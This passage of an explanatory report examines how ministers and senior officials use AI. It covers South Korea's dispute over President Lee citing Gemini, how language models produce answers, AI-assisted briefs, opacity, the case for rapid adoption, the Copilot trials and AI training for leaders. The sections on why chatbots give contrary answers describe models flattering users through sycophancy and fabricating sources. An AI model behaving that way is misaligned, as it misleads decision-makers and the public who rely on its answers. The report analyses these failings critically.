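# Senior officials' understanding of AI and its use in high-level government decisions

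## How AI reaches ministers and senior officials

Governments have used computer systems for decades to pay benefits, collect taxes and forecast budgets. Since chatbots became ordinary office tools in the mid-2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) has also reached senior officials, meaning the ministers, heads of government, top civil servants, agency heads and military commanders who make or approve major public decisions. It reaches them in three ways: they ask chatbots themselves, they read briefs that staff prepared partly with AI, and they run departments whose systems sort cases, flag risks or produce forecasts. Most of the recent change comes from large language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and produce answers, summaries and drafts. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are one way of using them. In the autumn of 2026, South Korean politics took up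 the question of whether senior officials know enough to use these systems well, and whether anyone could tell if they did not.

### The Gemini dispute in South Korea

On 2 October 2026 South Korea abolished its prosecutors' office and set up two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service. On 20 October the investigation agency's first chief, Kim Ji-yong, sat in on a Cabinet meeting under President Lee Jae Myung. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reported that the opposition objected because his agency might one day have to investigate the president, the ruling party or the government. The objection was consistent with custom. According to figures from the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, cited by the Chinese outlet 观察者网 in *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), no prosecutor general attended a Cabinet meeting in the 25 years from 2000, and police chiefs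 attended three times. Lee had been breaking with that custom since around the turn of the year.

On 21 October Lee replied to the critics on X, under the heading "I asked Gemini". The post cited Article 66 of the constitution, which places executive power in a government headed by the president, and the articles of the Government Organization Act on his power to supervise agencies. It also cited Article 12 of that act. *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (뉴스토마토, 2026) reported that this article lets the heads of important central agencies attend Cabinet meetings and speak on their own business if the prime minister designates them. The rest of the post was advocacy, and in the long extracts printed by the news site Insight in *李대통령 “제미나이에 물어봤다... 중수청장 국무회의 참석 배제 주장은 위헌적 궤변* (김, 2026), Gemini's text called the critics' position "sophistry" and a dangerous idea that would put investigators in a sanctuary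 beyond democratic control. Lee added in further posts that he would not direct a particular investigation, just as he would not tell a minister which permits to grant.

The main opposition People Power Party also used Gemini. At a party leadership meeting on 22 October, Kim Jae-won, a member of its Supreme Council, played about three minutes of a spoken conversation with the chatbot, as 김 (2026) reported for the news site Wikitree in *이재명 대통령 'AI 답변' 논란에...오늘 청와대가 밝힌 입장*. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, had asked Gemini about a different subject, Lee's criminal trials, which have been on hold since he took office, according to 김 (2026) in *장동혁 "제미나이가 '李 재판' 재개하라더라*, a report for iNews24. The Chosun Ilbo also asked Gemini its own question.

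| Who asked | Question, as far as the press gave it | Gist of Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|
| President Lee | Unknown | Keeping the two chiefs out is "sophistry" that denies the president's legal power to supervise them |
| Kim Jae-won | Could attendance by the investigation agency or police chief damage public trust in fair, neutral and independent investigations? | Attendance alone is enough to create the impression that independence is wavering |
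| Chosun Ilbo | Is it right to have the heads of investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings? | It is uncommon under the Cabinet's rules, and in principle they are not among those who attend |
| Yoon Sang-hyun, People Power Party lawmaker | Unknown beyond its subject, the agency chief's attendance | Regular attendance is inappropriate |
| Jang Dong-hyeok | What should happen about Lee's trials? | They should of course resume |

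Some of this contradiction is only apparent. The answer Lee posted concerned legal power and Kim's concerned public confidence, and an arrangement can be lawful and still look bad. The Chosun Ilbo's answer is also compatible with Lee's articles, because if attendance depends on the prime minister's designation, an agency chief can lawfully attend as a guest without being a regular attendee. HuffPost Korea's *이재명, '중수청장 국무회의 참석' 비난에 제미나이 답변으로 반박* (김, 2026) reported a more awkward finding, that Gemini gave a different answer each time it was asked about the attendance.

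The day after the post, Sung Ki-hong, Lee's senior secretary for public relations, told reporters that the president "only checked facts on laws with the AI" and had not asked it how to govern. Sung added that Lee had taken the same position on 13 October, at a Cabinet meeting broadcast live. Lee said he had cited Gemini to show how the criticism clashed with basic logic and facts, not because he lacked the answer. In April, he had already told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that Gemini sometimes answers off the point.

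The defence covers part of what he posted. Anyone can check in the statute book which article governs Cabinet attendance, but the law cannot settle whether the critics are guilty of sophistry. Accounts also differ on whose words the public was reading. An official in Lee's office told reporters that the post had not copied Gemini's answer wholesale and that the term "unconstitutional" was the president's own judgement. *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026), a report in the Segye Ilbo newspaper, treated the same term as part of the answer he had made public. If the official is right, readers of the post could not tell the AI's text from the president's.

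Na Kyung-won, another People Power Party lawmaker, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The charge has so far been impossible to check because Yi's account and the Korean reports give the answer Lee received but not the question he typed.

### Why one chatbot gives contrary answers

A large language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far, and picks one, usually with some randomness. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Each answer is the result of hundreds or thousands of these steps.

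If the text so far reads "Executive power belongs to the government, headed by the", a model with Korean law in its training material will give "president" a probability close to one. After "The objection to their attendance is", the probability is spread over many candidates, including "understandable" and "sophistry". The earlier text makes some candidates more likely than others, but which one is chosen may still depend on chance. If it is "sophistry", the sentences that follow have to fit it, so a small difference early on can lead to an opposite conclusion.

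The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a large body of text well. They then train it further on judgements by people or other software about which answers are better. Current chatbots also generate intermediate reasoning before answering and can search the web, so a question about Article 12 may lead them to the statute. This makes mistakes on points of law rarer, but it helps less with questions of judgement, because their answers can't be looked up.

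Wording changes the answer because the question is part of the text that the model continues. "What is the legal basis for agency heads to attend?" leads towards statutes. "Could their attendance damage trust?" leads towards risks, and "Why is the objection unconstitutional?" already contains the conclusion. The text also includes parts that the user does not see. The company adds instructions, and a chatbot with a memory function adds notes from earlier conversations. Choi Eun-seok, a spokesman for the People Power Party, said on Korean radio that a user's past questions and opinions train the AI. Within a conversation, they can have a similar effect without any training, because the notes are placed before the new question.

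Because of the random choice, the same question can also get different answers. Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler made this point in an August 2026 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cited in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026). The columnist Lim Woong thinks regular users already know this, and writes in *Stop saying these things about AI* (Lim, 2026) that changing the premise, switching the model or asking at another hour may produce the opposite conclusion.

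Fabrication, often called hallucination, is harder to notice than this kind of variation, which anyone can see by asking twice. A model fabricates when it presents false content as fact, such as a ruling that no court gave or a quotation that does not appear in the cited report. It generates false content in the same way as true content. An invented case name can be fairly probable because it has the right form, and unless the system looks the case up, nothing checks that it exists. The invented source reads like a real one, so a minister cannot detect it by listening for hesitation, as he or she might with a nervous adviser.

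Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user seems to hold. Much of it probably comes from the later stage of training, which favours agreement because people who rate answers tend to like the ones that agree with them. Lim describes the systems as tuned to satisfy the user, so they agree unless the user pushes them to object. Heads of government already have many people around them who tend to agree with them.

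The Seoul dispute is consistent with this description but does not prove it. Each published answer suited the politician who published it. Leading questions or sycophancy would produce that pattern, but so would chance if each politician asked several times and published only the answer they preferred. Distinguishing these explanations requires controlled tests in which an experimenter changes only the opinion the user expresses.

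### What leaders have disclosed

Direct consultation needs no procurement, staff or meeting, which is a large part of its appeal. It also leaves no record in the official file unless somebody adds one. Lim knew of no head of state before Lee who had cited a chatbot to defend a government decision, but at least one other leader has used them privately. Ulf Kristersson, as prime minister of Sweden, told the business newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he quite often asked ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, and drew criticism at home for it.

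Donald Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One in September 2026, "I use AI. Yes, I do," but when they asked how, he said he did not want to tell them. Han notes that the exchange does not indicate whether he asks chatbots about policy or legal questions. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told The Washington Post that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. Learning the outline of a programme is a much lower-stakes use than settling a constitutional dispute, though Tuberville also votes on these programmes.

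The second route, through staff, has come to light mostly by accident. In the United States, a summary accompanying an amendment to a defence bill contained leftover text from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna defended her staff's use of AI. In Britain, a photographer caught an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking ChatGPT how to make his speech to the Welsh Labour conference of 14 November 2026 "a little more emotive". Downing Street responded that Burnham writes "most of his own speeches" (Lloyd, 2026, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*). The photograph shows that someone on the prime minister's team used ChatGPT, though to polish a speech rather than to choose a policy.

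Departmental systems are the oldest route and the least noticeable to the minister. A tax authority may use a model to choose which returns to audit, a justice ministry to forecast prison numbers, and an intelligence service to rank incoming reports. The minister never uses these systems directly, but they help determine which problems reach the top of the department and which figures describe them. The minister also answers to parliament when a system goes wrong.

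Very little is known about how senior officials actually use AI. The evidence consists of an interview, a refusal, a photograph, a stray paragraph, one president who wanted to win an argument, and the few chatbot records that ministries have released. There seems to be no public count of how often senior officials consult AI, on which subjects, or how often an answer changed a decision. The known cases are also not a representative sample. Accidents reveal careless use, and politicians who volunteer information have good reason to pick harmless examples. Ministers who kept quiet about their use would be missing from this list, whether they checked every answer or none.

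### One paper, from desk to signature

The staff route matters because most big decisions reach a minister as a written submission that many people have worked on. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a transport minister has to decide whether to keep a subsidy for rural bus routes.

An AI-assisted brief is a paper for a decision-maker that staff researched, summarised or drafted partly with AI. It might begin when an analyst with a week to review forty studies and three thousand replies to a public consultation has a language model summarise them. A colleague may catch a false claim in the summary, but nothing in the text would show that it omits a study with contrary findings.

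The analyst then copies in a passenger forecast from the department's own machine-learning system for predicting demand. In the submission, the forecast appears in a table next to last year's ticket sales. The two numbers look equally reliable, even though the sales figure is a count and the forecast comes from a model that may have been trained on few rural routes.

Then the analyst asks the chatbot for three options, and it lists a full subsidy, no subsidy, and a reduced subsidy with a review after two years. The list is sensible, and the reduced subsidy looks attractive because it is the middle option. A different prompt might have produced other options, such as on-demand minibuses or transferring the money to local councils. AI can perhaps shape the decision most at this stage, because a minister rarely chooses an option that is not in the paper.

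The draft goes round for clearance. A lawyer and a finance official, each with a dozen other drafts to read, may comment on an AI summary rather than the full text. A manager then uses AI to cut the draft from twelve pages to four, which removes the warning on page nine that the forecast is weak for small villages.

The private office, the small staff that runs the minister's day, adds a half-page cover note before the papers reach the minister. By this stage, the note can be an AI summary of an AI summary. The minister reads it late in the evening and pastes it into a chatbot for a second opinion before ticking the middle option and signing. If that chatbot runs on the same model that drafted the options, the second opinion is not independent of the first.

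Formally, this process has human oversight, meaning that a person must review what an AI system produces and be able to overrule it. Half a dozen people reviewed the submission, but each could reasonably assume that someone earlier had gone back to the studies. Civil servants lost caveats and missed options long before chatbots, and a language model might have found the study that a tired analyst overlooked. But work done with a chatbot can be harder to reconstruct. A minister who doubts a figure can ring the analyst who wrote it and ask where it came from. If the analyst took it from a chatbot, the call helps only if somebody kept an audit trail, meaning the stored record of prompts, sources, model version, outputs, edits and approvals behind the decision.

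### Three reasons a system stays opaque

A minister who knows that AI produced a figure may still be unable to find out how. A system is opaque when its user cannot inspect how it turns inputs into outputs. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity, which need different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity: somebody knows how the system works but will not tell. A supplier may treat its scoring formula as a trade secret, or a tax authority may hide its criteria so that evaders cannot get around them. Lee's unpublished question to Gemini is a small example. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, and a minister can often require it in the contract, at least to a confidential inspector.

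Lack of expertise is a limitation of the reader. The department could hand over the complete code and documentation of the bus forecast, but a minister who had never learned to read either would not understand the forecast any better. Training helps, and so does an adviser who can read them. Such training should give officials what is usually called AI literacy, which means knowing enough about what AI systems do, and how they fail, to use and question them in one's job.

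The model's own complexity is the hardest to deal with, because it remains even after everything has been disclosed to an expert. A large language model computes each token from billions of numbers, few of which have a meaning that a person could state. Google's engineers have access to everything inside Gemini and would still struggle to explain why it produced "sophistry" rather than "understandable". If asked for its reasons, the chatbot generates more text by the same process, and that explanation may or may not match the computation that produced the answer. The remaining options are to test the system from outside, on many questions with known answers, and to check the particular output against other evidence. A minister can do the second without any understanding of the model, in this case by reading Article 12.

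These reasons often apply to the same purchase. A department may buy a forecasting service whose supplier keeps the design secret, whose documentation no official could follow, and whose predictions the supplier cannot fully explain either. Releasing the documents would solve only the problem of secrecy.

### Too much reliance, too little, and the right amount

Officials who cannot inspect a system still have to decide what to do with its output. Researchers have settled on a few terms for the mistakes they can make. Automation bias is following a machine's output when the evidence or one's own better judgement should have prevailed, as when a transport minister accepts a forecast of empty buses although the local council has just sent photographs of full ones. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's correct advice because it comes from a machine. For example, a minister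 might dismiss a sound forecast on the grounds that no computer understands village life.

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It differs from general trust or distrust, which can lead an official to accept bad advice or reject good advice. Over-reliance means accepting AI output more often, or with less checking, than its accuracy and the stakes justify. The term is broader than automation bias and describes more a habit than a single slip. An official can over-rely on a system for months without harm if it happens to be right during that time. Because the stakes matter as much as accuracy, a tool that is wrong one time in fifty is good enough to sort a minister's post but far too unreliable to decide on its own whether a missile warning is real.

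Applying any of these terms requires knowing whether the advice was right. Passenger numbers will show within a year or two whether the bus forecast was right, and the wording of a statute can be checked in five minutes. There is no such check on whether the head of an investigation agency should sit with the Cabinet. A president who agrees with a chatbot on that question may be relying on it, or may have already made up his mind, as Lee's office insists he had at least eight days before.

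## The case for adopting AI quickly in government

Supporters of rapid adoption want to compare AI with the advice that senior officials get without it, rather than with an ideal process in which experts read everything and can account for every step. Ministers decide in a hurry, on briefs that arrive late, leave things out and tend to favour the department that wrote them.

### How governments decide without AI

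Laura Gilbert, who once ran the data science team at 10 Downing Street, writes in *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026) that policymaking at its best involves months of research, costing and consultation. But more than once she saw "four blokes from the same school" make a policy overnight in a Downing Street room, over pizza and beer, for announcement in the morning. Other policies come from a minister who is already sure of them, and nobody in the room has the standing or the incentive to correct a misunderstanding.

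Her most expensive example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. It split the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community, and gave low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies. The ministry paid them by results, although reoffending data take two years to arrive and nobody can attribute them to a single provider. It ran no pilot and overrode probation staff's objections. It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. After the reform, slightly fewer offenders reoffended, but those who did committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

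In 2022 the same ministry made a much cheaper decision, telling prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources said that soft language had damaged public confidence, but Gilbert could find no polling on the subject. She presumes the decision-makers had not read sixty years of research on labelling, some of which found that perceived stigma predicts reoffending after release. She knows of no study showing that the word "resident" itself reduces reoffending, but she objects that nobody found the research and weighed it.

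The 2022 labelling decision supports the case for AI more strongly than the 2014 probation decision. A language model could have summarised the labelling research in minutes, and might have given ministers knowledge they lacked. In 2014 the people who ran probation knew what was wrong and told the ministry, so an AI system would have added one more objection for ministers to overrule. Ministers might have found the objection harder to dismiss as self-interest than when it came only from staff defending their own service, but that depends more on ministers than on AI.

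### What AI could add

The simplest gain from AI is that officials can get through more text. The British government says its Consult tool groups replies to public consultations a thousand times faster than human analysts. Another tool, Redbox, summarises submissions and other policy papers, and Computer Weekly reported that it had more than 1,000 users across the Cabinet Office and the science and technology department. An analyst with three thousand replies on rural buses would probably read a sample closely and skim the rest. A language model can process them all, and do so again when the minister asks a new question the next day.

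AI can also work across departments. A transport ministry sees the cost of a bus subsidy in its own budget, while the benefits may appear in health or employment. A model with access to all three departments' papers could compare these costs and benefits, which no single department has much reason to do. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024) proposed the most ambitious version of this idea, a National Policy Twin to help every minister make "agile, aligned, strategic decisions".

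A minister can also ask a chatbot, at any hour, for the best case against a plan that all of their advisers support. Unlike an official, the chatbot does not risk a promotion by disagreeing. The minister has to ask for the opposing case explicitly, because sycophancy leads chatbots to agree with users, and they will often say a plan is sound when asked whether it is.

Using AI to "read everything" still requires choosing a method. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, ran 63 United Nations texts through four ways of using AI. Officials' options range from an analyst pasting documents into a chat window, through a script that sends a whole archive to a commercial model, to a statistical model that maps the contents of a collection nobody has time to read. They found no technical criterion for choosing a method. Someone has to weigh speed and cost against depth and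 oversight, and the choice shapes the evidence that a government acts on, so two teams acting in good faith could give AI the same files and bring their minister different evidence.

Supporters of adoption also answer the complaint that AI is opaque by arguing that human advice is opaque too. A minister cannot inspect how an adviser reached a recommendation. The adviser may have forgotten which study was decisive, or may offer a respectable reason for a view that came from loyalty to the department. Developers test models on hundreds of questions with known answers, but nobody routinely tests advisers this way, so the error rate of ordinary briefs is mostly unknown. If 5% of the factual claims in a brief were wrong, compared with 3% in an AI summary, a minister who rejected the summary because of its errors and relied on the brief would be worse informed.

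This argument uses the right standard of comparison, but it also matters whether errors are shared, which an error rate does not measure. Forty analysts in forty departments make different mistakes, and a colleague who has read something else may notice them. If all forty use the same model, they may all make the same mistake in the same week. A government that adopts AI quickly will tend to buy a few products for everyone, which makes shared errors more likely.

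### Who argues for speed, and why

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, wrote its 2024 report with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients. The foreword's two signatories acknowledge that one of them leads a technology company. They call the state's "bias towards caution" a mistake, arguing that caution feels safe to the state because it will still exist next year. They consider investing in AI mostly "low-risk, high-reward" and write that "the price of inaction may be higher still".

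The institute uses backlogs to show that delay harms people. It estimated that better triage could clear the backlog of new claims for Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, within ten months, for less than £100,000 in extra processing costs. Although triage is casework, a minister decides whether to buy the system, and each month of hesitation keeps disabled people waiting. Newspapers and auditors can investigate a claim that an AI system wrongly refuses, but a claim that sits in a queue for a year looks like normal business and is easy to overlook. The institute wanted the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, to review how it judges value for money so that departments could tolerate more risk of failure.

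British ministers of both main parties have made similar arguments. Parker's *Harder, better, faster, stronger* quotes Oliver Dowden, who called AI a "silver bullet" when he was Conservative deputy prime minister. David Lammy, Labour's deputy prime minister at the time, told an OpenAI conference in October 2025 that governments and companies that hesitate "will quickly fall behind". In that speech, published as *Deputy Prime Minister speech at the OpenAI Frontiers Conference*, he promised shorter waits, fewer errors, lower costs and better outcomes. His main example was Justice Transcribe, which records and writes up probation officers' meetings with offenders. Eighty per cent of the officers surveyed said it improved their engagement with the people they supervise. Lammy did not discuss the quality of ministers' own decisions, apart from mentioning faster consultation analysis.

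Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the prime minister, made the political case for adopting AI quickly in January 2026. *Move fast. Fix things* (Jones, 2026) starts from a public service that everyone agrees is not working and a public frustrated by the pace of change. Jones conceded that ministers in roles like his had promised to fix the state before, and that the public had not believed them.

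The most senior official to take up the cause is Antonia Romeo, who as cabinet secretary heads the British civil service. She added leading the adoption of AI to her published objectives a few days before her annual lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November 2026 (Hill, 2026, *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall*). In the lecture, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, Romeo (2026) called this "an unprecedented moment for us to change". She recalled that on her second day as a civil servant, 26 years earlier, the facilities team apologised for mistaking her grade. By evening they had taken away her six chairs with arms and brought four without, to match her lower rank. She said that probably nobody had intended to spend energy on moving furniture, but rules designed for another purpose had produced that result.

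Romeo placed her reforms in the tradition of the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854, which founded the permanent civil service after it became clear that patronage could no longer govern a rapidly modernising country. She wants to keep the values that grew out of the report, including impartiality and objectivity, and said government should use AI only if it can still explain its decisions.

The difficulty of meeting that condition depends on what counts as an explanation. Hardly any use of a large language model would pass if officials had to describe how the model computed its answer, but most could pass if they only had to give reasons that stand up without the model. A minister who keeps the bus subsidy can cite ticket sales, the law and the replies from villages, whichever tool first put them together. A decision is harder to explain when the model's output is itself the reason, as with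 a passenger forecast that nobody can derive in another way. The Tony Blair Institute similarly said that governments should block systems that are not safe and explainable and rapidly embrace those that are.

Irish ministers received a comparable argument the same month. A paper for a Cabinet committee presented AI as a way to improve services and waiting times for citizens, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). A month earlier, the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, had urged critics to look at the positives and ruled out "displacement" in the public service, The Irish Times reported in *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). If no jobs go, the wage bill will not fall much, so the benefits of AI will have to come mainly from better or faster services.

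### What the Copilot trials measured

The best-known evidence on savings comes from British trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The largest is the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot over the same months, and the Department for Work and Pensions published *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Arzilli, Lynch and Page).

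| Evaluation | Participants | Time saved | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 staff in 12 organisations, 30 September to 31 December 2024 | 26 minutes a day | Users estimated their own savings |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to randomly selected staff, October to December 2024 | Small savings on most tasks, largest for writing; scheduling and making images took longer | No estimate of what would have happened without the tool |
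| Arzilli and colleagues | Copilot users compared with non-users | 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks | Non-random licences, self-reports, no measurements from before the trial |

In the large trial, 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. But the figure of 26 minutes saved rests on users' estimates of how long tasks would have taken without it. Microsoft's promotional article *AI Data Drop* also describes the results as self-reported. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, nevertheless said that the pilot highlighted significant productivity boosts, as quoted in ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*.

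The work and pensions evaluators went further by comparing users with colleagues who had no licence. They estimated that users' job satisfaction was 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and that users rated the quality of their work 0.49 points higher. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reported the evaluators' acknowledgement that, without random allocation or earlier measurements, they could not rule out that the people who received licences had been more satisfied or more efficient to begin with.

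The business and trade evaluators looked most closely at how people used the time they saved. They used diaries, interviews and observed exercises as well as usage data, though only about 300 participants agreed to let them analyse their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. Copilot users made slides more than seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Users spent extra time on other tasks, some of it on work they took up only because they had the tool. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported that the evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement either.

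That result does not show that Copilot failed to raise productivity, because the pilot was small, short and poorly suited to detecting a modest gain. Copilot in late 2024 was also much weaker than the models now on sale, so supporters can fairly object to treating these trials as conclusive evidence about AI in government. For the same reason, the 26 minutes is weak evidence of what a current model would save.

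### Why saved minutes are not better decisions

The trials measured only the time saved, so even precise results would leave most of the case for AI in high-level decisions untested. In an interview in *Strategies, Approaches and Critical Lenses to Use and Manage AI with Integrity* (de Cuijper, 2026), Sofia Romansky of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies described the original promise that generative AI would supply pre-processed information and free people for work that needs human attention. For the saved time to benefit the minister deciding on rural buses, the analyst would have to spend the spare 26 minutes checking the weak forecast for small villages rather than answering the next email. The check would have to find a problem, the correction would have to get through clearance, and the minister would have to choose differently because of it.

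They also measured time only for the person drafting, which is where AI saves it. Suppose an analyst saves ten minutes by having a model write a section, but the five people who clear the paper each need three more minutes because the text is longer or they trust it less. The government has lost five minutes, and the analyst will still report saving ten. An analyst who starts from a fluent draft may also miss flaws in the argument that people often discover when they try to write it down themselves.

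To show that the tool improves decisions, a trial would have to give it to some policy teams and not others, then have experts judge the teams' submissions without knowing which teams had the tool. None of the Copilot trials did this, and most of the 20,000 participants presumably never brief a minister.

### Where the billions come from

The Tony Blair Institute's headline figure is £40 billion a year, or £200 billion over five years. The foreword says that government could save "up to" that amount with existing technology, while the summary omits "up to" and describes the figure as productivity improvements after upfront and running costs. Productivity improvements may not save the Treasury cash, because the same staff may answer more letters. A talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), a conference series for software developers, describes the sum as an estimate of opportunity rather than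 of savings already delivered.

The British government is aiming for gains of £45 billion a year across the public sector, with AI tools central to reaching that target, according to *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025). A government review calculated that figure in January 2025 by estimating the gains from fully digitising public services, so only part of it depends on AI.

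By a rough calculation, faster drafting cannot produce savings as large as these totals. Britain had 549,660 civil servants in March 2025. If each saved 26 minutes a day, as in the trial, over 220 working days, they would save about 52 million hours a year. At an assumed cost of £30 an hour, that is worth about £1.6 billion, less than 4% of the target. Applying the same saving to all of the roughly six million people in the public sector, including nurses and teachers who spend little of the day using Word, gives about £17 billion, still well short of the target.

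The £1.6 billion would also come as staff time, not cash. If a thousand officials each save 26 minutes a day, they free the equivalent of nearly 60 full-time posts, but no post falls vacant because the savings are spread across all of them. Lammy's estimate that AI could save his department 240,000 days of administration a year, equivalent to about a thousand staff, needs the same caution. He planned to reinvest the time in rehabilitation, which avoids the need to turn hours into cash but makes the benefit harder to measure.

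### Spending savings before they exist

The main objection to rapid adoption is that governments may build promised savings into their budgets before anyone has achieved them. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the Treasury to direct departments to include AI proposals in their funding bids, and departments will usually promise savings to justify the AI systems they propose. If the Treasury then cuts a department's budget by that amount, the department loses staff as planned whether or not the system works. The remaining staff have the same workload as before, plus a new tool to supervise, and possibly less time to check what it produces.

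The British plans make this a realistic worry. Dunton (2026), in *Moves between central government and wider public sector ‘will become the norm’*, reported that the government's Rewiring the State paper of August 2026 contains measures expected to make the civil service "smaller and more strategic". That ambition has several motives, and does not prove that a department has already spent savings from AI. Gilbert's own example of bad policy is a better warning, because a government could adopt AI in exactly the same way. The Ministry of Justice forecast £10.4 billion in benefits from Transforming Rehabilitation, skipped the pilot, and had no early measure that could have shown the forecast was wrong.

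Supporters reply that small gains are to be expected when a department adds a tool to an unchanged process. If a submission takes twenty working days and drafting accounts for three of them, a tool that halves the drafting time brings the paper to the minister a day and a half sooner. The other seventeen days are still spent waiting for data, clearance and a slot in the diary. To gain more, the department has to redesign the whole workflow, for instance by letting lawyers and finance officials comment on a shared draft with linked sources from the first day, instead of passing a finished text from desk to desk. The Irish paper similarly presents AI as a catalyst for rethinking government.

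People who build and study these tools broadly agree, but they recommend less haste. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, concluded from its work on a policy tool called Policy Atlas that government cannot fully use AI until it has fixed the foundations. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, wants to remove the barriers that keep policy and digital officials from working together, starting with training and secondments. Otto (2026) argues in *Civil servants can build better services through AI* that reformers must make the changes with workers, not impose them, if AI is to reach its full potential. These steps take time and money at the start, so they are hard to reconcile with a budget that has savings planned for the first year.

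The workflow argument is plausible, and the arithmetic of the twenty-day submission is hard to dispute. But supporters can use the argument to excuse any failure by saying that the department did not change enough, and redesign may remove steps that looked like delay but caught mistakes. Departments could guard against both problems by applying Gilbert's complaint about probation to AI. Before running a pilot, they would decide which early results would count as failure. For the bus submission, they might count the days from the minister's request to a finished paper and the factual errors that a second analyst finds in it.

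## The case for training the people who decide

A pilot with agreed signs of failure helps only if someone senior can recognise those signs in the results. Many of the officials and researchers who work on AI in government see this as the weak point. A minister who cannot judge an AI output may approve a bad one or reject a good one, whatever rules the department has written. The power to overrule a system is also of little use to a minister who doesn't know when to use it, so on this view senior officials' knowledge comes before every other safeguard.

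Claudia Lundie, who leads data learning in a Home Office directorate, told a conference panel that AI literacy starts with confidence and "the questions to ask". She said training should turn leaders into "effective owners" of AI systems rather than technical experts. *Civil servants need AI confidence, not just coding skills, say government leaders* (Horton, 2026) also quotes Gemma Elsworth of the Department for Work and Pensions, who wants everyone to have a broad understanding of AI, "from the person who keys in data to our most senior leader", and regards ignorance as a security risk.

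### What officials know about AI

No published survey seems to have tested ministers or permanent secretaries on AI. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of public servants at all levels, who mostly rated themselves.

Poland's digital ministry surveyed more than 8,000 officials, of whom about 84% rated their knowledge of AI as basic or intermediate and 3% as advanced, according to Poland Insight's *Artificial Intelligence Training Urgently Needed in Poland's Public Administration, Experts Say*. In New Zealand, only 12% of surveyed public servants had been trained to use AI at work, NZ Herald reported. The British figures are from autumn 2025. The UK Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025) reported that 28% of civil servants felt confident using AI at work. A month earlier, PoliticsHome's *Nearly Half Of Civil Servants Doubt They Will Get Proper Training* (2025) reported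 a survey by Prospect, a union for mid-ranking and specialist staff, in which 49% of respondents were not confident of getting the training they needed.

Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, collected answers from 5,000 of them in a 2025 international survey and reported leaders' answers separately. Among the leaders, 41% said their organisation had a plan for buying AI systems, and 36% said it was getting its data ready for them (Apolitical, 2026). These questions were about organisations, and a leader whose organisation has a purchasing plan may still be unable to judge what it buys. Apolitical also provides AI training, so it has an interest in finding that officials need more of it.

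These numbers suggest that most public servants have had little or no training and know it. They are weaker evidence of competence, since an official who feels confident may be wrong and one who ticks "basic" may ask excellent questions.

Some indirect evidence about heads of government comes from Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry, which heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs during the pandemic. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, said that his counterparts elsewhere in Europe had complained of the same problem in their own leaders. These leaders were dealing with epidemiology, but using AI takes much the same skill, because most AI systems output a probability that somebody has to interpret.

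### Sixteen officials and an invented election threat

The closest look at how senior officials handle AI output is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study by Hughes, Carter and colleagues for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes intelligence assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned it to learn how analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning findings that come partly or wholly from machine learning or generative AI such as language models.

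The team worked from June 2023 to January 2024. It reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. It then ran a tabletop exercise, in which 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies talked through a simulated election security crisis. The researchers made up the outputs of a fictional but plausible classification system and watched what the officials did with them.

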